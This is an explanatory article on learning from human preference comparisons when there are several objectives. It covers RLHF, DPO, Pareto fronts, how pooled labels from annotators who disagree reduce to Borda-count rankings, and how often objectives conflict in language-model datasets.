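# Learning from human preferences over several objectives: conflict, compromise and the cost of asking people

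## How a policy is learned from comparisons, and what several objectives change

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a system from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The best known, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helps turn a raw language model into a chat assistant, and researchers use the same idea to train simulated robots. These methods suit tasks for which nobody can write down a good score. For example, most people can tell a well-scrambled egg from a bad one, but few could write a formula that measures the difference from a robot's sensor readings.

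Many tasks have more than one objective. A delivery robot, for example, should arrive quickly and conserve its battery. Driving faster uses more energy, so no amount of training can make the robot both as fast and as energy-efficient as possible, and people differ on how much energy a faster trip is worth. Whoever trains such a robot from comparisons must choose how to combine the two objectives and find people to answer the comparisons. Working out how many answers are needed to reach a good compromise draws on preference learning and multi-objective optimization, two fields that developed mostly separately.

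### Policy, trajectory and return

In reinforcement learning, a system at step $t$ is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, a number for how good that step was. It chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, which gives every possible action a probability in every state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and each step within two degrees of the target earns a reward of 1. One possible policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

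A trajectory is the record of states and actions that a policy produces when it runs. The return of the policy is the total reward it collects on average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since $J$ is a single number, any two policies can be compared, and either one has the higher return or they tie.

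Language models fit the same scheme, but each episode has only one step. The state is a prompt, and the action is the whole response. In the standard setup, as Lambert explains, the response does not determine the next prompt, and the model receives one reward for the whole response. A "behaviour" is therefore a piece of text in a chat assistant, whereas in robotics it is a few seconds of movement.

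### The preference-learning loop

All of this requires the reward $r$. Preference-based methods replace it with an annotator, usually a person, who answers preference queries. The loop has four steps.

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. An annotator sees two short segments of those trajectories and says which is better. The answer is a label.
3. Supervised learning fits a reward model $\hat r$ to all the labels so far.
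4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with $\hat r$ standing in for the missing reward. Then the loop starts again.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran this loop on simulated robots and Atari games. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. Annotators could also declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or mark the clips as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data.

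Collecting comparisons repeatedly during training matters because an improving policy reaches situations that the early clips never showed, and a reward model fitted only to those clips is unreliable there. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

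The 2017 work was more an advance in scale than a new idea. An earlier system called TAMER had people score an agent's actions, and other researchers had trained systems from comparisons on small problems with hand-made features. Christiano and colleagues showed that the approach also worked with deep neural networks. AI laboratories began applying it to language models in 2019, and it became famous with ChatGPT. It is now one of several stages of what developers call post-training, alongside imitating good answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

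### From labels to a reward

Step 3 needs an assumption that connects rewards to answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\hat R(A)$ be the sum of the model's rewards over behaviour $A$. The probability that the annotator prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve written as $\sigma$. When the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. A reward advantage of 1 gives about 73%, an advantage of 2 about 88%, and an advantage of 4 about 98%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

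Fitting the reward model means making the observed answers as probable as possible. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B,y)} \Big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A) \Big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the annotator chose $A$, 0 if they chose $B$, and one half for a tie. If the model gives $A$ a reward 2 higher than $B$'s, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss when the annotator chose $A$ and 2.13 when they chose $B$. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce the total loss, and the pairs that the model confidently gets wrong have the largest effect on them.

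Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding 100 to the score of every behaviour changes no prediction. The scale of the rewards depends on how consistent the annotator is, with more consistent answers on the same task fitting larger reward gaps. A learned reward for speed is therefore not measured in metres per second, nor is one for energy measured in joules. This is harmless with one objective, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned reward to zero mean and a constant spread. With two learned rewards it is a problem, because weighting them equally means little until somebody has fixed their units.

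The Bradley–Terry model idealizes people. It implies that their mistakes vanish when the gap between two options' scores is large enough. Tired annotators still make mistakes in such cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random. A more serious problem is that no score can represent some preferences. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert points out that people's preferences drift while they label, depend on how the question is framed, and can be cyclic when the options are complex. If somebody prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, no reward function agrees with all three answers, regardless of the number of labels.

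### Direct preference optimization

For language models there is a way to skip the separate reward model. The standard aim is to find a policy with high reward that stays close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The KL term measures how far the two models' response probabilities have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it was fitted to.

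Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known exact solution of this problem and read it backwards. If $\pi$ is the best policy for some reward, then that reward must equal $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to one prompt share that extra term, and since the Bradley–Terry model looks only at differences, it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with $y_w$ for the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected:

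$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training makes the chosen response more likely than it was under the reference model and the rejected one less likely, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a policy that has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The bracket is then $0.1 \times \log 4 \approx 0.14$, which corresponds to a 53% chance of the observed answer, so training still pushes strongly on this pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting by error.

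In tests on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the two-stage method. It normally trains on a fixed set of labels, so the loop runs only once. Its reward is implicit, but it is still one number per response.

### When the reward is a vector

With several objectives, each behaviour has a list of scores, one for each objective. The reward becomes a vector $\mathbf r = (r_1, \dots, r_m)$, and so does the return, $\mathbf J(\pi) = (J_1(\pi), \dots, J_m(\pi))$. Suppose a delivery robot has two objectives, speed and energy saving, and training can produce four policies: F drives fast, S saves energy, M takes a middle course, and D drives slowly and wastes a moderate amount of power. The last two columns of the table show weighted scores.

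| Policy | Speed | Energy saving | Score at weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score at weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8.4 |
| M | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| S | 2 | 10 | 6 | 3.6 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. M dominates D because it scores 7 on both objectives and D scores 5, so nobody who cares about speed and energy has a reason to run D. None of F, M and S dominates another, because each step towards speed gives up some energy saving. These three make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that, unlike in the single-objective case, returns give only a partial order over policies, and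 picking the best one takes extra information about how to trade off the objectives.

The commonest way to supply that information is a weighted sum. Choose weights $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to one and score each policy by

$$u(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, J_i(\pi)$$

This is a scalarization, a rule that turns the vector back into one number. With equal weights, M scores highest, with 7 against 6 for both F and S. With weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for energy, F scores highest, with 8.4.

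M wins when the weight on speed is between 0.375 and 0.625. F wins above that range, and S wins below it. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore changes nothing, but raising it to 0.65 drops the robot's energy score from 7 to 2. This is one reason Hayes and colleagues object to the common practice of tuning a single hand-made reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. The outcome is hard to predict from the weights, and the engineer who sets them is in effect deciding a trade-off that the people who will live with the result should decide.

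The policies that win for some choice of weights form the convex coverage set, here F, M and S. (Strictly, a coverage set needs only one winner for each choice of weights, so it may leave out policies that only tie.) In the example this set coincides with the Pareto front, but the two can differ. A fifth policy that returned (8, 5) would be on the Pareto front, because nothing in the table dominates it, but no weights would select it. It would beat M only if speed weighed more than 0.667, and F only if speed weighed less than 0.6. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) draw such a point, in a concave part of the front, in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*.

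How much this matters depends on whether the robot may choose at random. If it runs F on one trip in three and M on the others, its average return is (8, 5.33), which dominates the fifth policy, so the dent disappears. Hayes and colleagues give the general result: if random policies are allowed, mixtures of policies from the convex coverage set are enough for every scoring rule that rises with each objective, including rules that are not weighted sums. But no single trip returns (8, 5.33), and a good average is of little use to a person who gets only one outcome. Hayes and colleagues mention medical treatment, where patients would probably object to medicines picked at random.

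Weighted sums can also fail to pick out a single policy. When the weight on speed is exactly 0.625, F and M both score 7, and so does every random mixture of the two. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) treat this as a basic defect of the method, along with its tendency to select corners of the front. They instead score a policy by a smoothed version of its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, they prove that every choice of positive weights has exactly one best return under this score, and that this return changes gradually as the weights change. Their proof does not extend to the neural networks they use in practice.

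The word "preference" can be confusing in this literature because it has two meanings. Yang and colleagues and Kubo and colleagues use it for a weight vector, while Christiano and colleagues use it for a person's answer to one comparison. A "preference-conditioned" policy takes weights as an input and may involve no annotators.

### Several criteria, or several people

A reward vector can describe one person who cares about several things, or several people who care about different things or weigh the same things differently. Papers often don't distinguish these cases, and an ordinary reward model combines them in a single number. According to Lambert, that number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the annotators' psychology and culture, and the interface they used.

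Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study a single teacher with several criteria. Each label consists of two segments, a weight vector, and the teacher's preference under those weights. The same teacher can prefer F to M when speed has weight 0.8 and energy 0.2, and M to F when the weights are equal, without contradiction. A scripted annotator, a program that answers from a hidden reward, can apply such weights exactly. It is much less clear that a person can compare two segments as though speed mattered exactly four times as much as energy.

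In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) start with several teachers, each with fixed weights over underlying objectives that the learner never observes. A further set of weights determines how much each teacher counts. In their illustration, the environment has three hidden rewards, for forward velocity, jump height and energy use, and two teachers weight them differently. The learner ends up with a reward vector with two entries, one per teacher.

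The robot example shows how the two levels relate. Suppose one annotator gives speed a weight of 0.8 and energy 0.2, and a colleague gives speed 0.2 and energy 0.8. Their scores are (8.4, 3.6) for F, (7, 7) for M, (3.6, 8.4) for S and (5, 5) for D. Each entry is now a person's score instead of the score on an objective, but the same definitions apply. M still dominates D, and F, M and S still form the front. If both people count equally, the weighted sum over people equals the weighted sum over objectives with weights of 0.5 on speed and 0.5 on energy, so M again has the highest total.

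The two levels therefore reduce to one, and merging them does little harm to the arithmetic, as long as everything is linear and everyone agrees on what speed and energy saving are. But one of the two parties (groups of people who share one reward function) may care mainly about noise, which is not on the list, or may count as "fast" a ride that the other finds merely jerky. The parties then have no common set of objectives to weight, and each needs its own reward. Linearity can also fail if the designer combines the parties with a different welfare function, such as the score of the worst-off party.

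One annotator with two criteria and two people with different preferences give different kinds of labels, even where the arithmetic is the same. The single annotator can say separately which clip is faster and which uses less energy. Two people who are both asked "which is better?" about F and S will contradict each other, because one scores the clips 8.4 and 3.6 and the other scores them 3.6 and 8.4, and neither is mistaken. To learn anything about either person from such labels, the designer has to know who gave each one.

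### Two costs

Training uses two resources, labels and environment samples, which are easy to confuse because "sample efficiency" can refer to either. Labels are answers from an annotator. Environment samples are interactions with the task or simulator that need no human answer. For a language model, the equivalent is a response that the reward model scores without anyone reading it. Query complexity counts only the labels needed to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence.

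The 2017 results were practical because Christiano and colleagues asked for feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, although each task had only one run with human labels, and one of the authors did the labelling for two of the tasks. To teach a car in a driving game to keep level with traffic, they used roughly 1,300 queries and 4 million frames, or about 3,000 frames per answer.

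Methods can trade simulator time against human labels. Adikari and colleagues let the agent explore on its own before the first query, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states, so that annotators later see varied clips instead of random twitching. This uses simulator time to make each label more informative. *SENIOR* (2025), a preference-based method for a single reward, handles the two separately, with one component that selects informative pairs and another that steers exploration. Theoretical work has been slower to separate them. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that existing algorithms with proven guarantees require a human answer in every round of learning, which is impractical.

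Adding objectives increases the labelling work more than the simulation work. One recorded trip of the robot provides evidence about both speed and energy use, so the same simulation serves both objectives. But a judgment about which of two trips was faster gives no information about energy use, and if the annotator has to judge each objective separately, every pair needs two labels instead of one.

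## Conflict between objectives, and what pooled comparisons hide

The two annotators who contradict each other about the delivery robot will go on doing so, however many times anyone asks them, because they want different things. Two objectives conflict on a pair of behaviours when one behaviour scores higher on the first objective and the other scores higher on the second. For objectives $i$ and $j$ and behaviours $A$ and $B$, the condition is

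$$\big(r_i(A)-r_i(B)\big)\,\big(r_j(A)-r_j(B)\big) < 0$$

The same definition applies to two parties if each party's reward replaces an objective's score. A tie on either side makes the product zero, so it does not count as a conflict.

Whether two objectives conflict depends on which pair of behaviours is being compared. Speed and energy saving conflict on five of the six possible pairs of F, M, S and D, but not on M and D, because M is better on both. If training had produced only M and D, the two objectives would never have conflicted.

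People with different weights can prefer the same behaviour even when the objectives conflict. F is faster and M saves more energy, but somebody who gives speed a weight of 0.8 and somebody who gives it 0.7 both prefer F (8.4 and 7.6, against 7 for M). If everyone takes a weighted sum of the same objectives with positive weights, they can disagree only about pairs on which the objectives conflict, because a behaviour that dominates another has the higher sum under all such weights.

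### Conflict, noise, indifference and ambiguity

If the two annotators each answer half of the questions about F and S, the labels split evenly. An even split can also have several other causes, and the designer would need to respond to them differently.

Noise is variation in one person's answers to the same question. In the robot example, the gap between F and S is 4.8 for both annotators but in opposite directions, so under the Bradley–Terry model each annotator picks their own preferred option more than 99% of the time. Asking each person twice would therefore distinguish conflict from noise, which is impossible with one anonymous label per pair.

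Indifference means the two behaviours are equally good on every objective, so it does not matter which one the policy learns. Ambiguity means the annotator cannot judge from the clip, perhaps because it ends before the robot arrives. A longer clip would resolve that ambiguity, but not a conflict between objectives.

An annotator may refuse to choose for any of these reasons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) points out that practical methods discard the pair whatever the reason, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Some of the discarded pairs show where the objectives conflict.

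### Why one reward model cannot fit two kinds of annotator

Designers pool most preference datasets, fitting one reward model to everybody's labels without recording who gave each label or which objective it was for. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information hidden context, which includes both the annotator's identity and the instructions. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators compared some chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both parts gets no record of which criterion the annotator used for each label.

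Suppose both robot annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with the scores from the example as their rewards. Under that model, the log-odds of an answer, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, equal the reward gap. Reward gaps add along a chain, so if X is 1 above Y and Y is 2 above Z, X is 3 above Z. Pooling averages the annotators' probabilities, and the log-odds of those averages do not add in this way.

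1. Both annotators put M above D by 2, so 88% of the pooled labels favour M. The log-odds are 2.
2. The first annotator puts F above M by 1.4 and chooses M 20% of the time. The second puts M above F by 3.4 and chooses M 97% of the time. Together they choose M 58% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.33.
3. A single reward model that fits both facts must put F above D by $2 - 0.33 = 1.67$. It then predicts that F beats D 84% of the time.
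4. In fact the first annotator chooses F over D 97% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so F wins only 58% of the labels.

No three scores for F, M and D can match all three percentages. Collecting more labels only measures the 58% more precisely.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove the general point with a cycle of three options. In any Bradley–Terry model,

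$$P(1 \succ 2)\,P(2 \succ 3)\,P(3 \succ 1) = P(1 \succ 3)\,P(3 \succ 2)\,P(2 \succ 1)$$

because the same exponentials appear on both sides. Their counterexample is an equal mixture of one annotator with rewards 1, 2 and 3 and another with rewards 1, 2 and 4. The left side comes to 0.0478 and the right side to 0.0491. These two people rank the options identically and differ only in how strongly they prefer the third, and even so no single Bradley–Terry model describes them exactly. The misfit is tiny in this case and large in the robot's, so how much it matters depends on how far people really disagree.

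### What the pooled model learns instead

A reward model that cannot fit the labels still settles somewhere. At the minimum of the cross-entropy loss, raising or lowering the score of any single option brings no improvement. Setting the derivative for option $A$ to zero gives

$$\sum_B \mathcal D(B)\,\sigma\big(\hat r(A)-\hat r(B)\big) \;=\; \sum_B \mathcal D(B)\,P(A \succ B)$$

where $\mathcal D(B)$ is the share of option $B$ among the alternatives in the dataset. The right side is the real chance that a random annotator prefers $A$ to a randomly drawn alternative. The left side is the model's prediction of that chance, and it rises with the score $\hat r(A)$. Options with a higher chance of beating a random alternative therefore end up with higher scores.

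That chance is called the Borda count, after a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled preference learning ranks options by Borda count when the dataset samples all pairs equally often. Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to uneven sampling and to DPO, where the policy's implicit reward follows the Borda count.

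With one kind of annotator, the Borda count reproduces that annotator's own ranking. With two kinds, it can still reproduce the ranking by average score. If the dataset samples the four robot policies equally, M has a Borda count of 0.64, F and S have 0.50, and D has 0.36. Their average scores of 7, 6, 6 and 5 give the same order, although pooling does not preserve the relative sizes of the gaps.

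Shirali and colleagues use the average reward across people as their standard. This is a familiar rule, though whether it is the right way to combine people's preferences is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on numerical ratings converges to this average even when it ignores who gave each rating. Comparisons lose this property because they record only which option won. On the S-shaped curve that relates reward gaps to choices, a person facing a gap of 3 already picks the higher-reward option 95% of the time, so a gap of 10 can add at most five percentage points.

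People with strong feelings lose most when comparisons are pooled. Shirali and colleagues describe a population in which 90% prefer one response by half a point, while 10% find it offensive and rate it 10.5 points below the alternative. The alternative has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1, but the offensive response wins 56% of the pooled votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a more everyday case, a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot is trained to mention it less. This helps the majority a little but hurts the students who needed to know about the grant.

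### The ranking depends on which alternatives were sampled

The Borda count of an option depends on its opponents. With one kind of annotator this makes no difference to the order, but with several it can reverse it. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally large groups:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
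| Reward for group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the best average and narrowly beats response 1 head to head, with 50.2% of the labels. But response 1 beats response 3 57.5% of the time, while response 2 does so only 52.0% of the time, so response 1 gains on response 2 as response 3 becomes more common in the dataset. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common, the pooled ranking puts response 2 first when response 3 makes up less than about 3.7% of the alternatives, and response 1 first when it makes up more.

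The annotators' preferences are the same in both datasets, and even unlimited labels would not remove the reversal. In language model training, a model usually generates the alternatives that annotators compare, so replacing that model could change which answer they appear to prefer. Shirali and colleagues find that, with even sampling, adding noise also swaps responses 1 and 2. They halve every reward gap in the choice probabilities, which makes all the annotators less consistent without changing what they want.

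### Short, medium and long summaries

Pooling can also favour an option that hardly anyone cares for. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a company trains a model to summarize documents, and its annotators fall into three equally large types. Type A strongly favours long summaries, type B strongly favours short ones, and type C mildly prefers a medium length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
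|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

The average reward puts short and long summaries level, at 4/3, and medium ones behind. Now compare a medium summary with a short one. Types A and C both prefer medium by 1 and choose it 73.1% of the time. Type B prefers short by 3 and chooses medium 4.7% of the time. The pooled share for medium is

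$$\frac{0.731 + 0.047 + 0.731}{3} \approx 0.503$$

against 0.497 for short. The comparison with a long summary comes out the same by symmetry, and short against long is an even split. Medium therefore has the highest Borda count, although it is the favourite only of the type that cares least.

The fitted reward model would score medium summaries just 0.013 above short ones, which would suggest that the population has no real preference about length. Under the standard objective with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that produces all three lengths equally often, the average reward leads to 28 short summaries for every medium one, while the pooled reward leads to 1.14 medium summaries for every short one.

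A designer would be unlikely to notice the margin in the data. The standard error of a share near one half is $0.5/\sqrt n$ with $n$ labels, and the share for medium exceeds one half by 0.00318. For that to equal two standard errors,

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.5}{0.00318}\right)^2 \approx 99{,}000$$

Detecting the preference at two standard errors therefore takes about 100,000 labels on this one comparison. With 1,000 labels the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, five times the margin, so medium and short are almost equally likely to come out ahead. More labels would eventually show which option is preferred, but that option has the lowest average reward. By contrast, a few comparisons between long and short from any one member of type A would reveal a preference that holds 98% of the time.

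### What no amount of anonymous data can reveal

Changing the loss function alone would not fix this failure, because populations whose average rewards favour different options can produce the same pooled labels. Suppose that 60% of labels favour option X over option Y. Everybody might lean slightly towards X, with a reward gap of 0.41, in which case the average reward also favours X by 0.41. Or two thirds might prefer X by 2.2 and choose it 90% of the time, while the remaining third prefer Y by 10 and practically always choose it. The average reward then favours Y by 1.9.

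Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this impossibility for two options and annotators who make no mistakes. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any number of options and any preference model in which the answer probabilities change smoothly with the reward gap. One of their proofs adds more and more people who are indifferent between the options, while strengthening everyone else's preferences so that the average reward stays exactly the same. The labels become indistinguishable from coin flips. Since this works for every ranking by average reward, no method can recover the ranking from the labels. Avoiding this result requires some record of who gave which labels, though even knowing that two labels came from the same person helps.

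Siththaranjan and colleagues instead try to detect where a pooled model is unreliable. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a spread of possible scores rather than a single number. They trained a model this way on the combined HH-RLHF data, without specifying which labels were about helpfulness and which were about harmlessness, and the spread was wide where the two goals conflicted. Many jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, work by setting those goals against each other. Penalizing responses with a wide spread made the reward model much less likely to prefer the jailbroken answer.

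This is a useful warning of conflict, but it cannot measure conflict in general. The two populations in the 60% example produce identical labels despite having very different spreads of opinion. Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator that minimizes a sum of losses over anonymous labels can reliably recover how much the reward gap varies between people. Nearly all practical methods work this way. The spreads that distributional preference learning estimates must therefore depend partly on what the method assumes about noise.

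### How much pooling matters on real questions

Shirali and colleagues looked for the problem in surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned to neither party or declined to say (7%), then estimated each answer's reward in each group from how often that group chose it.

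The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first when all alternatives were sampled equally often, although every group ranked it second or third. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first, which was the top choice of Republicans and the second choice of the smallest group. Moving a fifth of the sampling from some alternatives to others was enough to change the Borda winner.

Shirali and colleagues found that uneven sampling could change the Borda ranking in 306 (20%) of 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, and could change the winner in 136 of those. Half of the changes required moving less than 23% of the sampling. In most cases, however, the Borda ranking agreed with the average reward, which they suggest is because the political groups often gave similar answers.

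The survey evidence is indirect, because respondents did not compare two options, and a question about someone's own next car does not ask how a model should behave for everyone. The estimates also treat all disagreement within a political group as noise, as pooling does for the whole population, so the 20% figure may understate how common real conflicts are.

Shirali and colleagues found a moderate effect in a language model. They relabelled the HH-RLHF responses using three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the pooled labels. The reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs and the DPO policy on 67.4%. Both figures were about four percentage points higher when the models were trained only on labels that all three types agreed on. Because length is easy to learn and the annotator types were invented,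 the result mainly confirms that the effect persists in a real network.

### Letting annotators answer "incomparable"

A forced choice also hides conflict within one person. Someone who cares about both speed and energy may be unable to say whether F or S is better. Drago and colleagues propose offering four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in some way. They treat the last answer as information about where the objectives conflict.

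To learn from these answers they extend the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\delta$ be the list of differences between the two behaviours, one for each of $d$ objectives. Each answer receives a score:

- first better: $\tfrac12(\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_d)$
- second better: $-\tfrac12(\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_d)$
- equally good: $\alpha$
- incomparable: $\gamma\sqrt d\,\mathrm{std}(\delta) + \beta$

The probability of an answer is $e^{\text{score}}$ divided by the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over all four answers. The standard deviation $\mathrm{std}(\delta)$ is large when the objectives conflict. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the annotator uses the last two answers, and $\gamma$ describes how sensitive they are to conflict. With one objective and only the first two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

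For the robot, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ as illustrative values, the model predicts:

| Pair | Difference in speed and energy | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and D | (2, 2) | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |
| F and M | (3, −5) | 2% | 12% | 12% | 74% |
| F and S | (8, −8) | <1% | <1% | 1% | 98% |

The extra answer makes fitting harder. The standard Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the reward difference, so it has no false minima where an optimizer could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no sensible model of the four answers can have a convex loss. Sensible here means that a clear preference is the most likely answer when one option is far better on every objective, "equally good" is most likely when the options do not differ, and "incomparable" is most likely when the objectives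 are in extreme conflict.

The difficulty comes from symmetry. If F and S are incomparable, so are S and F, so the "incomparable" label must be likely at both $(8, -8)$ and $(-8, 8)$. At their midpoint, $(0, 0)$, "equally good" must be the most likely label. In the example, the penalty for an "incomparable" label is close to 0 at both extremes and 1.74 in the middle, so it cannot be a convex function, which is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

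An optimizer may therefore stop at a solution that is only locally best. When each reward is a linear function of known features, Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error in the predicted answers. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound has the form

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C_1}{\sqrt N} + C_2\, P(\text{incomparable})$$

where $N$ is the number of labels and $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the problem. Quadrupling the labels halves the first term and leaves the second untouched, so the guarantee is weakest where conflict is common. This is an upper bound, and the real error may be smaller. For two objectives they also describe a procedure that finds the true minimum by solving many convex problems, which removes the second term. Nobody has an efficient equivalent for three.

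Even a perfect fit leaves the individual rewards partly unknown. An "incomparable" label shows that the objectives conflict over F and S, but not which one each objective favours. The labels determine the sum of the objectives, and so the policy that is best when all of them count equally. They do not determine the size of the conflict, because a more sensitive annotator facing a milder conflict would give the same answers. With two objectives, the designer also does not know which of the two learned reward functions is speed, but could find out by asking somebody which of a few clips is faster. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards explain the labels equally well. These sets differ by rotations that blend the objectives, so the first learned objective might be a mixture of speed, energy saving and noise.

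With two objectives, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true rewards, although the search may miss part of the Pareto front. With three objectives, the guarantee is only approximate, and Drago and colleagues call it vacuous for more than three. They also assume that the designer knows the number of objectives. Their results are mathematical, illustrated with a small grid world, so it is an open question whether people would answer "incomparable" only when objectives really conflict or whenever a comparison is tiring.

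A fourth answer, "incomparable", also does not help with conflict between parties. The two robot annotators each firmly prefer one of F and S, so neither would choose it, and their pooled labels would still split evenly.

### How often objectives conflict in language-model data

Some public datasets rate each response on several criteria, so researchers can count conflicts directly. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) did this in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* for seven pairs of objectives, each including helpfulness. Their conflict rate is the share of response pairs, excluding ties, on which the two objectives favour different responses. They used HelpSteer, which people scored, and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored.

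They wanted to know whether the conflict rate could predict, before any training, whether one model can improve on both objectives. As a second measurement, they had the starting model answer a set of prompts, scored each answer on both objectives with a reward model called ArmoRM, and calculated the correlation between the two scores. Then they trained 7-billion-parameter models with multi-objective DPO, which learns from the helpfulness labels and uses a separate reward model to account for the second objective. For each pair of objectives, they tried five or six weights to balance the two.

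| Second objective | Dataset | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.03 | 0.98 | all |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.07 | 0.91 | all |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| More verbose | HelpSteer | 0.23 | −0.16 | 1 of 6 |
| Less verbose | HelpSteer | 0.77 | 0.16 | none |
| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 0.16 | 0.88 | none |
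| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.18 | 0.85 | none |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.19 | 0.81 | none |

The rates run from 0.03 to 0.77. The top figure is derived from the verbosity rate of 0.226 by reversing the objective, since a pair on which helpfulness agrees with "longer is better" conflicts with "shorter is better". In every other case, the objectives disagree on fewer than a quarter of the pairs.

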